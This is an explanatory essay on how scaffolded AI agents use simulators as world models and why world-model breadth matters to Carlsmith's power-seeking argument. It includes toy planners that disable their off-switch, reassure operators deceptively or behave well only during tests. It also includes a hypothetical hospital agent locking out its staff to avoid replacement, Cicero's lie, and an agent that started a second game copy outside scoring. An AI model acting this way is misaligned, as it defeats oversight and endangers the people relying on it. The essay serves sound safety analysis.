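Agents like this are *scaffolded*, meaning that a language model runs in a loop controlled by ordinary software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this software the *runtime* and describes a typical loop. The user gives a goal in words, and the runtime puts it into a prompt with a list of tools and the results of earlier steps. The language model writes some reasoning and names an action. The runtime carries out the action, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats until a stopping condition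 is met.

Most tool calls in this loop do not produce forecasts. For example, an agent may look up a current price or use Python to add up a column of figures. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) uses "world modeling" for almost any stand-in that takes fewer resources to use than the environment itself, including a record of similar past cases. In the predictive sense of the term, however, a tool provides a world model only if the agent can describe an action and get back what the action would lead to. Agents can get such forecasts from a ready-made simulator, a program they write themselves, a language model, or a copy of the environment.

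### Ready-made simulators and home-made ones

In 2022, researchers at Google built a system called Mind's Eye around the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each question about moving objects, one language model wrote code to set up the scene, MuJoCo ran it, and a second language model answered with the result in its prompt. Across 39 kinds of physics question, accuracy rose by an average of 27.9 percentage points without worked examples and 46.0 points with them. Because the system always ran the simulator, the language models never had to decide whether a simulation was worthwhile.

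Few environments come with a simulator, but an agent that can write code may be able to make one by turning its beliefs about the environment into a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced an early example, WorldCoder, in 2024. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes WorldCoder as writing a Python model from its experience, revising the model when it conflicts with a recorded transition, and planning with it. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model turn the description of a game into Python, then used tree search over the resulting program to choose moves. This did at least as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for moves directly in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented for the test.

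A program of this kind is about as explicit as a world model can be. People can read it, run it, and see which rule produced a bad forecast, which is hard to do with a neural network's weights.

The phrase "code world model" can also mean a neural network that predicts what programs will do, rather than a program that predicts an environment, as in WorldCoder. Meta's CWM (2025) is a language model trained partly on records of Python programs as they ran, so that it can predict how each line will change a program's variables. Programs are a large part of a programming agent's environment, so CWM does contain a world model in the relevant sense, but in its weights rather than in a tool.

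### Language models as simulators

The simplest way for an agent to get a forecast is to prompt a language model for one. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), one prompt tells a language model that it is a world model for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and asks it to imagine the next few steps. Another prompt passes the answer to the model that chooses the action. WebDreamer (2024) used a language model to describe what would probably happen after each possible click on a website. Its developers reported that it was competitive with an agent that tried the clicks on a sandboxed copy of the site, and that it was four to five times more efficient.

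The simulator and the agent may be the same language model with different instructions, as in the web agent that Deng and colleagues built. Calling the simulator then adds no knowledge to the system, but it can still change what the system does. Agent 2 at the fork, for example, had the right probabilities but acted from habit. If a runtime made it calculate the values of both options before every choice and passed only the better one to its controls, it would behave like Agent 3.

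Developers can also train a language model to simulate an agent's environment. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained two models on more than ten million records of agents at work in seven kinds of environment: command-line terminals, software projects, web search, websites, Android phones, desktop computers, and tools connected through a standard called MCP. Given the history and the agent's next action, the models predict what the agent would observe. In one example, the agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone and a model generates the checkout screen. In another, the agent runs a Python script and a model predicts that the script will run out of memory.

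Such a simulator depends heavily on how well someone describes the starting point. A model that has not been told which files are in a folder can only guess what a command to list them will print. Developers can also describe rare situations, such as a machine running out of disk space halfway through an installation, and have the model imitate them to train other agents to cope.

The Qwen team used the model mostly to train agents, not to advise them while they work. An agent trained this way need not call a simulator when it chooses an action, much like a fixed Dreamer policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, removed the separate simulator. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the agent's own network to predict what it would observe after each action. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a standard training method,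 success on a simulated shopping site rose from 66.5% to 70.5%, although the finished agent generated no forecasts when it acted.

Other systems do use forecasts when choosing an action. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) lets an agent simulate a series of tool calls and revise its plan before making any of them. *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) trains a small language model to predict a tool's reply or error message, along with the call's usefulness, chance of failure and duration. A tree search then uses these predictions to rank the available tools. On the hardest part of a large benchmark, the system scored 91.4% for ranking quality, against 90.2% for the best earlier system. The predicted delay contributed most to this result, partly because the method counts a failed call as using up all the available time. Like MuZero's model, this one can be useful for choosing actions even if it gets some details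 of the outcome wrong.

### Agents that had an exact simulator and did worse

The Qwen team argue that an agent able to predict the results of its actions "can in principle perform no worse" than one that can't. This is true if forecasts use no resources and the agent ignores unhelpful ones. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested how agents use forecasts in practice in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*.

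They gave nine models that work with both images and text a choice at every step. The model could carry out an action in the real task or try it in a simulator first. There were four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a target in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was a clone of the task in its current state, so its forecasts were accurate. Qian and colleagues then compared the results with those of the same models when they didn't know about the simulator:

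| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
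| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. The published rates are consistent with 684 trials per model, so the small gains for the two GPT-5 models could easily be due to chance, but Llama-4-Maverick's eight-point loss probably isn't. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. When Qian and colleagues required every model to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks.

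They also tested questions about pictures, such as how objects are arranged in space. The simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator, which produced images from the model's written request. Five of the nine models called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. No model's average accuracy changed by more than a point. Calling the simulator so rarely may have been sensible, since a video generated from a vague description is poor evidence about the real scene.

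Qian and colleagues put misuse of the forecasts at about 15%. Agents simulated the same moves repeatedly without making progress, kept revising plans instead of carrying them out, or misread the results. They also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it rather than compare several options. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between using a model as a *simulator*, to generate possible futures and choose between them, and using it as a *verifier*, to screen or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed. A verifier that only screens can stop a bad action but can't suggest a better one.

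Some of these findings are hard to interpret. GPT-4o helped to classify the reasons for success and failure, so the explanation of what went wrong depends partly on its classifications. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more, but they presumably call it more in difficult cases. In Qian and colleagues' published procedure, simulated and real steps count towards the same limit, so an agent that simulates every move can make at most half as many real moves. If the limit was tight, some of the loss came from running out of moves rather than from handling forecasts badly.

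Even so, the study shows that an agent can have access to an accurate world model and still not plan with it. A simulator that an agent ignores doesn't affect its plans, so it doesn't help the agent meet Carlsmith's definition.

### Later results

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey published three months later, repeats the warning that access to a simulator isn't enough. More recent experiments suggest that training can solve much of the problem. In *Train An Imaginative Agent*, a single network proposes an action, generates a picture of the result, and uses the picture to choose its next action. The researchers trained it on Sokoban levels with two boxes and tested it on levels with four, showing it the real board only once every five moves. It solved 40% of the levels, compared with 2% for a network trained to choose moves without pictures.

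To check whether the network was using its predictions, the researchers replaced them:

| Pictures available to the network | Sokoban | Pac-Man | Maze | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Blank images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| The last real observation | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| True results of its proposed actions | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

Accurate pictures raised success well above the level that the network's own predictions achieved in three of the four environments, so the content of the pictures mattered. The blank images would be weak evidence on their own, because the network had never seen any in training and they might have confused it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only success also taught the network to simulate one plan and move on to another only if it predicted that the first would fail. Qian and colleagues had identified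 this decision about when to simulate as one of the main things that agents got wrong. But the new network produces its own forecasts, so the experiment didn't test whether agents have become better at using a separate tool.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to such a test. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must discover what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), an agent wrote a Python model of each game, tested the model against its past observations, simplified it, and planned with it before acting. Using GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on average.

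That result didn't reveal whether the Python model was responsible. In the July follow-up, Rodionov compared four versions of the agent. One only had to keep a written description of how the game worked. Another also had to maintain a program that modelled it. A further version received regular instructions to simplify the program, and the last one also had to check that the program reproduced every recorded observation exactly. The average scores were:

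| Language model and reasoning effort | Description only | With program | With simplification | With exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with exact checks always did best, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used far more computing resources. It also received templates and other helper programs, so the checks may not account for all of its advantage. Each agent played each game only once, which makes the smaller differences unreliable.

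A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed every public level with the exact checks. At its highest effort, it also completed every level with only a written description, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. These games were public before the model's release, and Rodionov warns that the result might not hold for hidden games.

The strongest agent still had a world model. A description such as "the block slides until it hits a wall" lets an agent predict what a move will do, and agents in this version could still write short programs when they needed them. Rodionov compared different ways of keeping a model, not agents with and without one. Together with the Sokoban result, his experiments make it hard to treat the January findings as a lasting limit on what agents can do. They leave open how well current agents use a simulator that someone else provides and that they are free to ignore.

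### Which part of the system does the planning?

Even if an agent uses its simulator well, the language model that chooses the actions may know little about their consequences, and the simulator has no objective. It could seem that neither plans with a world model.

Carlsmith answers this worry with an example. A company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One AI system predicts how a plan would affect earnings. Another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. Only the combined system is trying to increase the company's earnings within the law. Carlsmith says that it has both agentic planning and strategic awareness, and that this is not accidental, because someone designed it to plan.

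The earnings predictor in this example does the job of a simulator that an agent calls. So Carlsmith's clause applies to the whole system, and a scaffolded agent that acts on a simulator's forecasts has a world model, whichever component contains it. No component needs to predict the results of the agent's actions by itself. For example, a weather service forecasts only the weather, but an agent that combines the forecast with the knowledge that rain ruins uncovered cement can predict what will happen if it sends cement in an open lorry tomorrow.

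Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers where it is. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, consulting it easily, and automatically trusting what it says.

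By that standard, most of the simulators that Qian and colleagues provided were not part of the agent's mind. GPT-5 consulted its simulator in only about a fifth of cases, and the agents often discounted the simulators' results. The Sokoban network's pictures meet the standard more easily, because the network produces one after each move it proposes and depends on them. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply to Clark and Chalmers that a thing can interact closely with a mind without being part of it, as a calculator does. Carlsmith wants to predict what a system will do, so he needs to know whether the forecasts reliably affect its choices and can leave open whether they belong to its mind.

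A scaffolded agent depends on its software more than Otto depends on his notebook. Without the notebook, Otto is forgetful but can still form a plan and leave the house. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that the software around a language model may hold its memory, select its actions, and connect it to the outside world, functions people usually consider central to thinking. The paper calls the boundary between the trained network and this software the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body. A network without the software can write a plan but can't carry it out, so the network alone is a poor choice of what to assess when asking whether an AI can "make and execute plans".

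The boundary between the network and its software is also shifting. Developers increasingly train networks by reinforcement learning on long series of tool calls, so the network learns when to call a tool, when to stop, and how to recover from an error. Companies may also sell the network and its software as a single product. The paper predicts that this will make agents more reliable but harder to oversee, because engineers will be able to see fewer of the important decisions.

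It is harder to decide which outside sources of forecasts belong to an agent's world model. An agent can email an engineer to ask what would happen if it restarted a server, but few people would call the engineer part of the agent's world model. A workable rule for Carlsmith's purpose is to include a source if the system's choices regularly depend on it and it will still be available in the situations we want to predict. An engineer who answers every such request within seconds would count under this rule. Carlsmith accepts something close to this. He notes that it may not matter whether a person or a machine performs one step in a modular system, if the person doesn't really constrain what the system does.

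### When someone removes the tool

Suppose the agent at the fork has only its table of stored values, but can call a simulator with the latest probabilities. After C deteriorates, the simulator returns 0.36 for B, and the agent takes A. Without the simulator, the agent goes back to its table and takes B. The agent plans only when the simulator is connected, though its network is the same either way. A claim that "the model" does or doesn't plan is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tools are connected.

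Tests of a bare language model are therefore a poor guide to what people can build with it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that small changes to the surrounding software can greatly affect performance, so a network may look less capable than it is until someone connects it properly.

Removing the simulator doesn't always return an agent to its former state, either. The agent may have saved the simulator's earlier results or learned from them. It may also be able to write a replacement, as the ARC-AGI-3 agents did, or find one. While developing his first agent, Rodionov found that it had apparently started a second copy of the game and used it as a simulator, where its moves wouldn't count towards the score. He changed the server to reject a second copy. An agent with a command line and some programming skill thus has a partial world model even before it has made one, roughly in the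 sense that it has the means to get one.

It is easier to test whether an agent plans when its simulator is a separate tool. An engineer can intercept the simulator's reply, change "the upgrade succeeds" to "the upgrade deletes the customer records", and see whether the agent still goes ahead. If it goes ahead whatever the reply, the agent was not using the simulator to make its choice. Editing the forecasts inside a network such as DRC takes months of research, because researchers must first find them.

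### Is a sandbox test a forecast or an action?

An agent that tries an upgrade on a copy of the database observes the result instead of calculating it, which sounds more like acting than modelling. Craik contrasted thinking with building a bridge and sending a train across it, and running a real train over a full-size copy of the bridge would seem to count as building rather than thinking.

But the test acts only on the copy of the database, and it serves as a forecast for the original because the agent learns what would probably happen to the original without changing it. Engineers use scale models of ships in the same way, and these still count as models when they are tested in real water. A clone is an unusually accurate model, and the agent can use it without understanding how the database works, as long as it knows that the copy and the original will respond alike.

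An agent that tests an upgrade on a copy of a system can be wrong about whether the copy will behave like the original. The copy may contain last week's data, or lack the thousands of customers who use the original while the upgrade runs. The agent can't test a message to a colleague this way, because nobody can copy the colleague, so it would have to predict the reply without a test.

Trying something in the real environment and then reversing it differs from simulating it, because the agent has already acted. The result predicts only what would happen if the agent did the same thing again. Whether this is harmless depends on how complete the reversal is. A chess program can take back a move on its internal board without a trace, but a developer who publishes a faulty update and withdraws it an hour later has still affected everyone who installed it. ARC-AGI-3 scores real and internal moves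 differently. A player can restart a level at any time, but the restart and the moves before it count as actions, while moves inside the agent's own program do not.

Some agents test the model behind a plan while carrying the plan out. One of the helper programs in Rodionov's agent takes a planned series of moves, predicts the result of each move before making it in the real game, and cancels the remaining moves if a prediction is wrong.

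The agent must also keep track of whether it is using the simulation or the real environment to distinguish forecasts from actions. In the study by Qian and colleagues, simulated and real results went into the same running record, and the agent had to remember which were which. An agent that mistakes the live database for the copy might delete real customer records while trying to predict the effect of deleting them. It would still be planning, but with a model that was wrong about which database it was connected to.

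## Why does it matter whether the model includes people and institutions?

An agent that tests an upgrade on a copy of a database can plan with a model that covers little besides that database. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning allows this, but his argument about existential risk also requires *strategic awareness*, which depends on how much of the world the model covers.

Carlsmith defines a planner as strategically aware if its models are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. He uses "power" to mean roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money, influence, or continuing to run.

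Carlsmith accepts that strategic awareness comes in degrees and offers a rough test. A strategically aware system plans using models that would let it answer, about as well as a person could, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers only the Go board. It can work out that a strong position in one corner will help it elsewhere later, which is a little like reasoning about power, but no move it can consider affects the computer it runs on. Carlsmith thinks that self-driving cars fail too, although their models include people. A car may predict that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, but its forecasts and route map don't cover what would happen if its owner decided to scrap it. A model can therefore include people as moving obstacles but leave out what makes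 them relevant to power, such as the fact that they can shut the system down or believe what it tells them.

### One planner with two models

Suppose a planner's only goal is to finish a task. It can start work at once or disable its off-switch first. Disabling the switch takes time, so a model that covers only the task predicts a 0.95 chance of success if the planner starts at once and a 0.90 chance if it disables the switch first. The planner therefore starts at once.

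If the same planner has a broader model that includes an operator with a 0.3 chance of switching it off before it finishes, working at once succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. Disabling the switch first still succeeds with probability 0.90, because the operator can't stop the planner afterward, so the planner disables the switch. Its objective still doesn't include survival or control; only its forecast has changed. Disabling the switch is the better option whenever the chance of being switched off is above about 5%.

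A system could also learn to disable the switch without foreseeing anything. Ben Garfinkel pointed out in his review of a draft of Carlsmith's report (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment report reviewer questions*) that a chess program will learn to protect its queen if it plays enough games, whether or not it can plan. An agent with a table of stored values that tried both options many times would end up with values of about 0.665 for working at once and 0.90 for disabling the switch. It would then disable the switch because that value is higher, without having any model of the operator.

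But this agent would have to practise on real operators, who would probably notice. Garfinkel compares it to a Bond villain who has to learn to take over the world by practising, the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Somebody would tell him to stop long before he got good at it. A planner with the broad model can disable the switch at its first chance, with no earlier attempts that might alert people. In this example, the planner needs the broad model to see the advantage of disabling the switch before trying it.

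### Breadth, accuracy, self-knowledge and use

A broad model leads to this choice only if several other things are also true. The table shows what the planner expects from each option in different versions of the example:

| Version of the planner | Work at once | Disable the switch first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its model covers only the task | 0.95 | 0.90 | Work |
| Its model includes the operator | 0.665 | 0.90 | Disable |
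| It thinks the operator intervenes only 2% of the time | 0.931 | 0.90 | Work |
| It doesn't know that the switch controls its own computer | 0.95 | 0.90 | Work |
| It can describe the operator but plans with the task model | 0.95 | 0.90 | Work |

The planner in the third row has a broad but inaccurate model. Its mistake happens to keep the switch intact, but a different mistake could lead a planner to try to disable it. Suppose tampering with the switch sets off an alarm, which lets the staff stop 60% of attempts. Disabling the switch then succeeds only 0.90 × 0.4 = 36% of the time, and the planner would do better to start work. If its model includes the operator but not the alarm, it will try to disable the switch anyway and probably fail.

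The fourth planner knows that an operator often switches off a certain computer but doesn't know that it runs on that computer. Its model may be very broad and still give it no reason to interfere with the shutdown. Carlsmith's two questions are about the system itself, so they test for some of this self-knowledge as well as breadth.

*Situational awareness* is a related term for a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) restates the argument with situational awareness among its preconditions, and defines it as a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. A system could have this knowledge while knowing almost nothing about companies or governments, or could understand politics very well without knowing whether its present conversation is a test.

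Like Agent 2 at the fork, the last planner in the table has the relevant knowledge but doesn't act on it, so Carlsmith wouldn't count it as strategically aware.

### A model that leaves out the agent itself

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, shows that an agent can have a very broad model of the world and still lack self-knowledge. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but in one sense no agent could have a broader model.

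AIXI's definition places the calculation that chooses actions outside the environment, which receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI also can't fully represent itself as part of the environment, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Critics call one consequence the "anvil problem". A robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happened, because it would assume it could keep choosing actions afterwards. It could learn from experience that damage to its arm reduces its reward, but it couldn't learn about its own destruction that way, because it would have no experience afterwards.

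An agent that doesn't model itself as an object in the world might still resist being switched off if it learned that low reward follows when someone presses the off button. But it would have no reason to protect the computer it runs on as such. An agent that does model itself this way can work out that people might unplug, copy or retrain it.

Retraining matters especially for deception. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a system might behave well during training solely to avoid being changed. For this to happen, they wrote, the system must care about what happens after its training updates, be able to model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

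To hide a bad objective during tests, a planner has to know how its developers select and change it, but it doesn't have to know anything about politics or money. Suppose developers test a planner that can disable its off-switch, and they retrain any version that tampers with it. If the planner's world model includes the operator but not the retraining, it will disable the switch in the first test, and the developers will see the problem. If its model also includes the retraining, it will leave the switch alone until it believes the tests are over. Knowing about the retraining makes the planner's behaviour in tests look better, although its objective hasn't improved.

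### Cicero: modelling people inside a game

Cicero, a program that Meta announced in 2022, plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so winning depends on persuading others and predicting whether they will keep their word. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

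Cicero predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far. It used these predictions to plan its own moves, then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Unlike AlphaGo, it therefore modelled people who could help it, betray it or believe it. It also planned to gain territory as a means of winning, which is power-seeking within the game.

Cicero nevertheless fails Carlsmith's test. Its planner searched only over moves in Diplomacy, so it could compare supporting an attack on Munich with abandoning it, but it could not compare finishing the game with having someone shut down the server. Its language network was also trained on general internet text and may have contained some knowledge of servers, but the planner could not use that knowledge.

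One incident suggests that Cicero's messages had little to do with its real situation. Peter Park and colleagues report in a later survey of AI deception that Cicero's computers once went down for ten minutes during a game. When another player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A person might tell that lie to hide the reason for being away, but Cicero probably wrote it because it was a likely reply in such a conversation, and nothing in its planning represented the outage.

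A system like Cicero can deceive people, but only for purposes that exist inside the game. If engineers connected a similar planner to a company's email, it could use the same method on employees, predicting their behavior and writing messages to suit its plan, and its goals might involve budgets and access rights.

### Options the planner never considers

A planner can have a broad and accurate model, know that the switch is its own, and use the model for every plan it considers, yet never consider touching the switch. It would then fail the last condition on agency in Carlsmith's 2025 essay, which is that the search includes a rogue option.

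Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a search can leave out a harmful plan. An honest employee may never have thought of embezzling, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. A sociopath may never have thought of robbing his elderly neighbour, but would gladly do it if the idea occurred to him. Both are harmless for now, but the sociopath's failure to think of the robbery is a mistake by his own standards.

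The planner in the second row of the table would be like the sociopath if it searched only plans that begin with work. It would choose 0.665 when 0.90 was available, and anything that widened its search could reveal the better option. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on this kind of omission, because people's safety would depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes.

He adds that earlier training can affect which plans a system considers, and that developers might one day be able to filter those plans directly. But he expects effective planners to search over a wide range of creative plans by default, since that's much of what makes them useful.

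### Seeing an advantage and taking it

So far the planner's objective has included only its task. Suppose it also subtracts 0.3 from the value of any plan that interferes with its operators. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.90 − 0.3 = 0.60, which is less than the 0.665 for starting work immediately, so the planner leaves the switch alone. Its model still predicts the full benefit of disabling the switch, but the penalty outweighs that benefit. A broad world model is therefore not enough to make a planner seek power.

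The philosopher David Thorstad bases a general objection on this gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with many different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as power. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and the welfare of others. The argument about existential risk needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

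In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is somewhat more favourable to the convergence claim, which holds that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in it, but thinks it may not predict much about what agents will do.

Garfinkel gave Open Philanthropy the example of a couch potato who spends his days playing video games. He can plan, and he understands what money and power would do for him, yet nobody worries that he will seize control of anything. Carlsmith agreed that the couch potato is a strategically aware planner, but replied that the man would probably do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so his behaviour depends partly on how hard power is to get. Carlsmith also thought the relevant comparison was with a couch potato who far outperforms people at science, hacking and persuasion, though he granted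 that excellent human scientists can be quite unambitious.

Like the couch potato's restraint, the penalty of 0.3 works only while the advantage it must outweigh is small. Disabling the switch is again the better choice if the operator's chance of intervening rises above about 37%. It is also better if the task becomes twice as important to the planner, since working at once is then worth 1.33 and disabling the switch is worth 1.80 − 0.3 = 1.50. Thorstad calls an extreme version of this *rapid swamping*, where an agent values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He accepts that such an agent would be dangerous but thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect one.

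In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some earlier work. Whether an AI seeks power depends on how its best rogue option compares with its best alternative, not just on whether it has some incentive to seek power. The comparison includes how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, and how much it fears failure. In the example, the penalty of 0.3 represents dislike of the means.

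A broader model can also weaken such a restraint by revealing ways around it. Suppose the charge applies only to tampering with equipment, and the planner predicts that a reassuring message would cut the operator's chance of intervening from 30% to 10%. Sending the message and then working succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and incurs no charge, so the planner sends it. To find this option, the planner needs a model of what the operator believes, which it didn't need to disable the switch. Carlsmith argues more generally that an AI that could take over the world in a great many ways would probably find at least one that its inhibitions didn't rule out.

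A model of people can also make a system safer. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad described this scenario to the language model GPT-4o, which replied that it wouldn't do this because the aim was to save lives. He argues that systems with this much understanding of morality are much less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. A planner whose model covered only tumours and drugs could not recognise that the plan would harm people.

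GPT-4o's answer shows that it could represent the objection to the plan, but the answer is weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could act. A system could use the same understanding of people to do what they want or to predict what would make them suspicious. How it uses that understanding depends on its objectives, which a world model doesn't determine.

### How broad does the model have to be?

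Carlsmith's two questions leave open a wide range of cases between AlphaGo and a person. He later collected the outside reviews of his draft in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and listed each reviewer's main objections in a table. Thorstad, who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.00002%, wanted more clarity about the required scope of strategic awareness. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who put the risk at 30%, also wanted a clearer account of the term, so the request didn't come only from sceptics.

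Garfinkel suggested a definition that would partly fix the scope by counting any system that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith liked the related idea that developers may have to build systems that "can figure out how to seize power but choose not to", but he had two reservations about the definition. It would include systems that can generate plans for gaining power without pursuing any objective. It would also exclude systems whose abilities would have made them powerful in 2021 but which can't gain much power later because everyone has improved their defences.

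In another reply to Garfinkel, Carlsmith explained that the condition matters because a planner with strategic awareness is, by definition, in a position to notice and respond to incentives to gain and keep power. This suggests, in answer to Thorstad's question, that the model has to be broad enough to link some form of power the system could get to some objective it has. How broad that is varies from case to case, so no single list of topics can define the requirement.

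On this reading, the planner with the off-switch needs a "broad" model that covers only one operator and one switch. It would do badly on Carlsmith's question about computing power. It could answer his question about being turned off, but only for the next few minutes, because its model doesn't cover what the company would do afterwards. It probably lacks strategic awareness in his sense, but it still disables the switch.

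Garfinkel's review also suggests why useful systems may acquire models this broad without anyone intending it. An autonomous weapon has to predict which actions will kill people, and it may be hard to build one that does this well but can't predict that killing its overseer would prevent a shutdown. If its model already covers death and buttons, it needs little extra knowledge to predict that a dead overseer can't press the shutdown button. This is one difficulty for proposals to make systems safer by keeping their models narrow.

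### Harm from a model of one firm or one network

Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to run its computer network. The agent's model covers user accounts, backups, monitoring software and the habits of the technical staff, but not courts, markets or governments. If the staff plan to replace the agent before it finishes a long task, its model is broad enough for it to predict that revoking their access would let it continue the task. If it did, the hospitals could lose access to patient records for days, and patients might die.

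Carlsmith's 2025 essay distinguishes between local and global vulnerabilities. People face a *local vulnerability* if an AI could succeed at rogue behaviour without seriously risking a full-scale loss of control. His example is an AI that could tamper with its own training to protect its values, but couldn't escape or take over anything. They face a *global vulnerability* if a failure would have a non-trivial chance of leading to a full-scale loss of control. An AI could do serious local harm with a model of only one network, particularly if people have already given it control of something important. To cause global harm, an AI acting alone would normally have to anticipate how the rest of the world would respond.

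A hospital agent that doesn't know about an outside security company may lock out the staff when a better-informed agent wouldn't. It might estimate a 0.90 chance of finishing its task if it locks them out and 0.665 if it doesn't. If the company would regain control half the time, the true chance after a lockout is only 0.45. An agent that knew this would leave the staff alone, at least until it found a way to deal with the company too. A model that includes only some of the relevant people and institutions can therefore lead to more failed attempts, which do damage but also alert people to the problem.

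Local failures could also add up. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns the total damage from many deployed systems, with a threshold of about a trillion dollars, and his 2025 essay considers AIs that go rogue independently of one another. He notes that such scenarios must explain why so many systems would fail in the same period, since people could otherwise correct one failure before the next. Part of the explanation is that copies of a single model are likely to share the same flaws. If a thousand hospitals used the same agent and its developer announced that it would replace every copy on the same day, each copy could reach the same conclusion from a world model that covered only its own hospital.

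## How well do current AI systems model people, institutions and their own situation?

The planner with the off-switch had to model its operator and, in later versions, an alarm and its own retraining. Researchers have good measurements of how well current AI systems predict groups of people and public events. They have fewer measurements of how well systems understand their own circumstances, and fewer still of how well a system predicts people's responses to its actions.

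### Predicting what one person will choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, Centaur, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on 160 experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. For people who were not in the training data, Centaur gave an average probability (geometric mean) of 64% to the choices they made. Llama without the extra training gave 56%, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments gave 57%.

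Centaur could also still predict people's choices after some changes to the experiments. Its training data included a gambling task with two options but no version with three. On a three-option version, it gave the choices people actually made a typical probability of 66%, compared with 38% for the psychologists' model and 33% for random guessing.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubt that Centaur understands the tasks it is tested on. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and removed the instructions, leaving only the record of what each participant saw and did. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four, and it did so again when Liu and Ding replaced the original instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". When they left only the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat those models on two tasks. People often repeat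 or alternate their choices in regular ways, so a model can learn those patterns without understanding the task.

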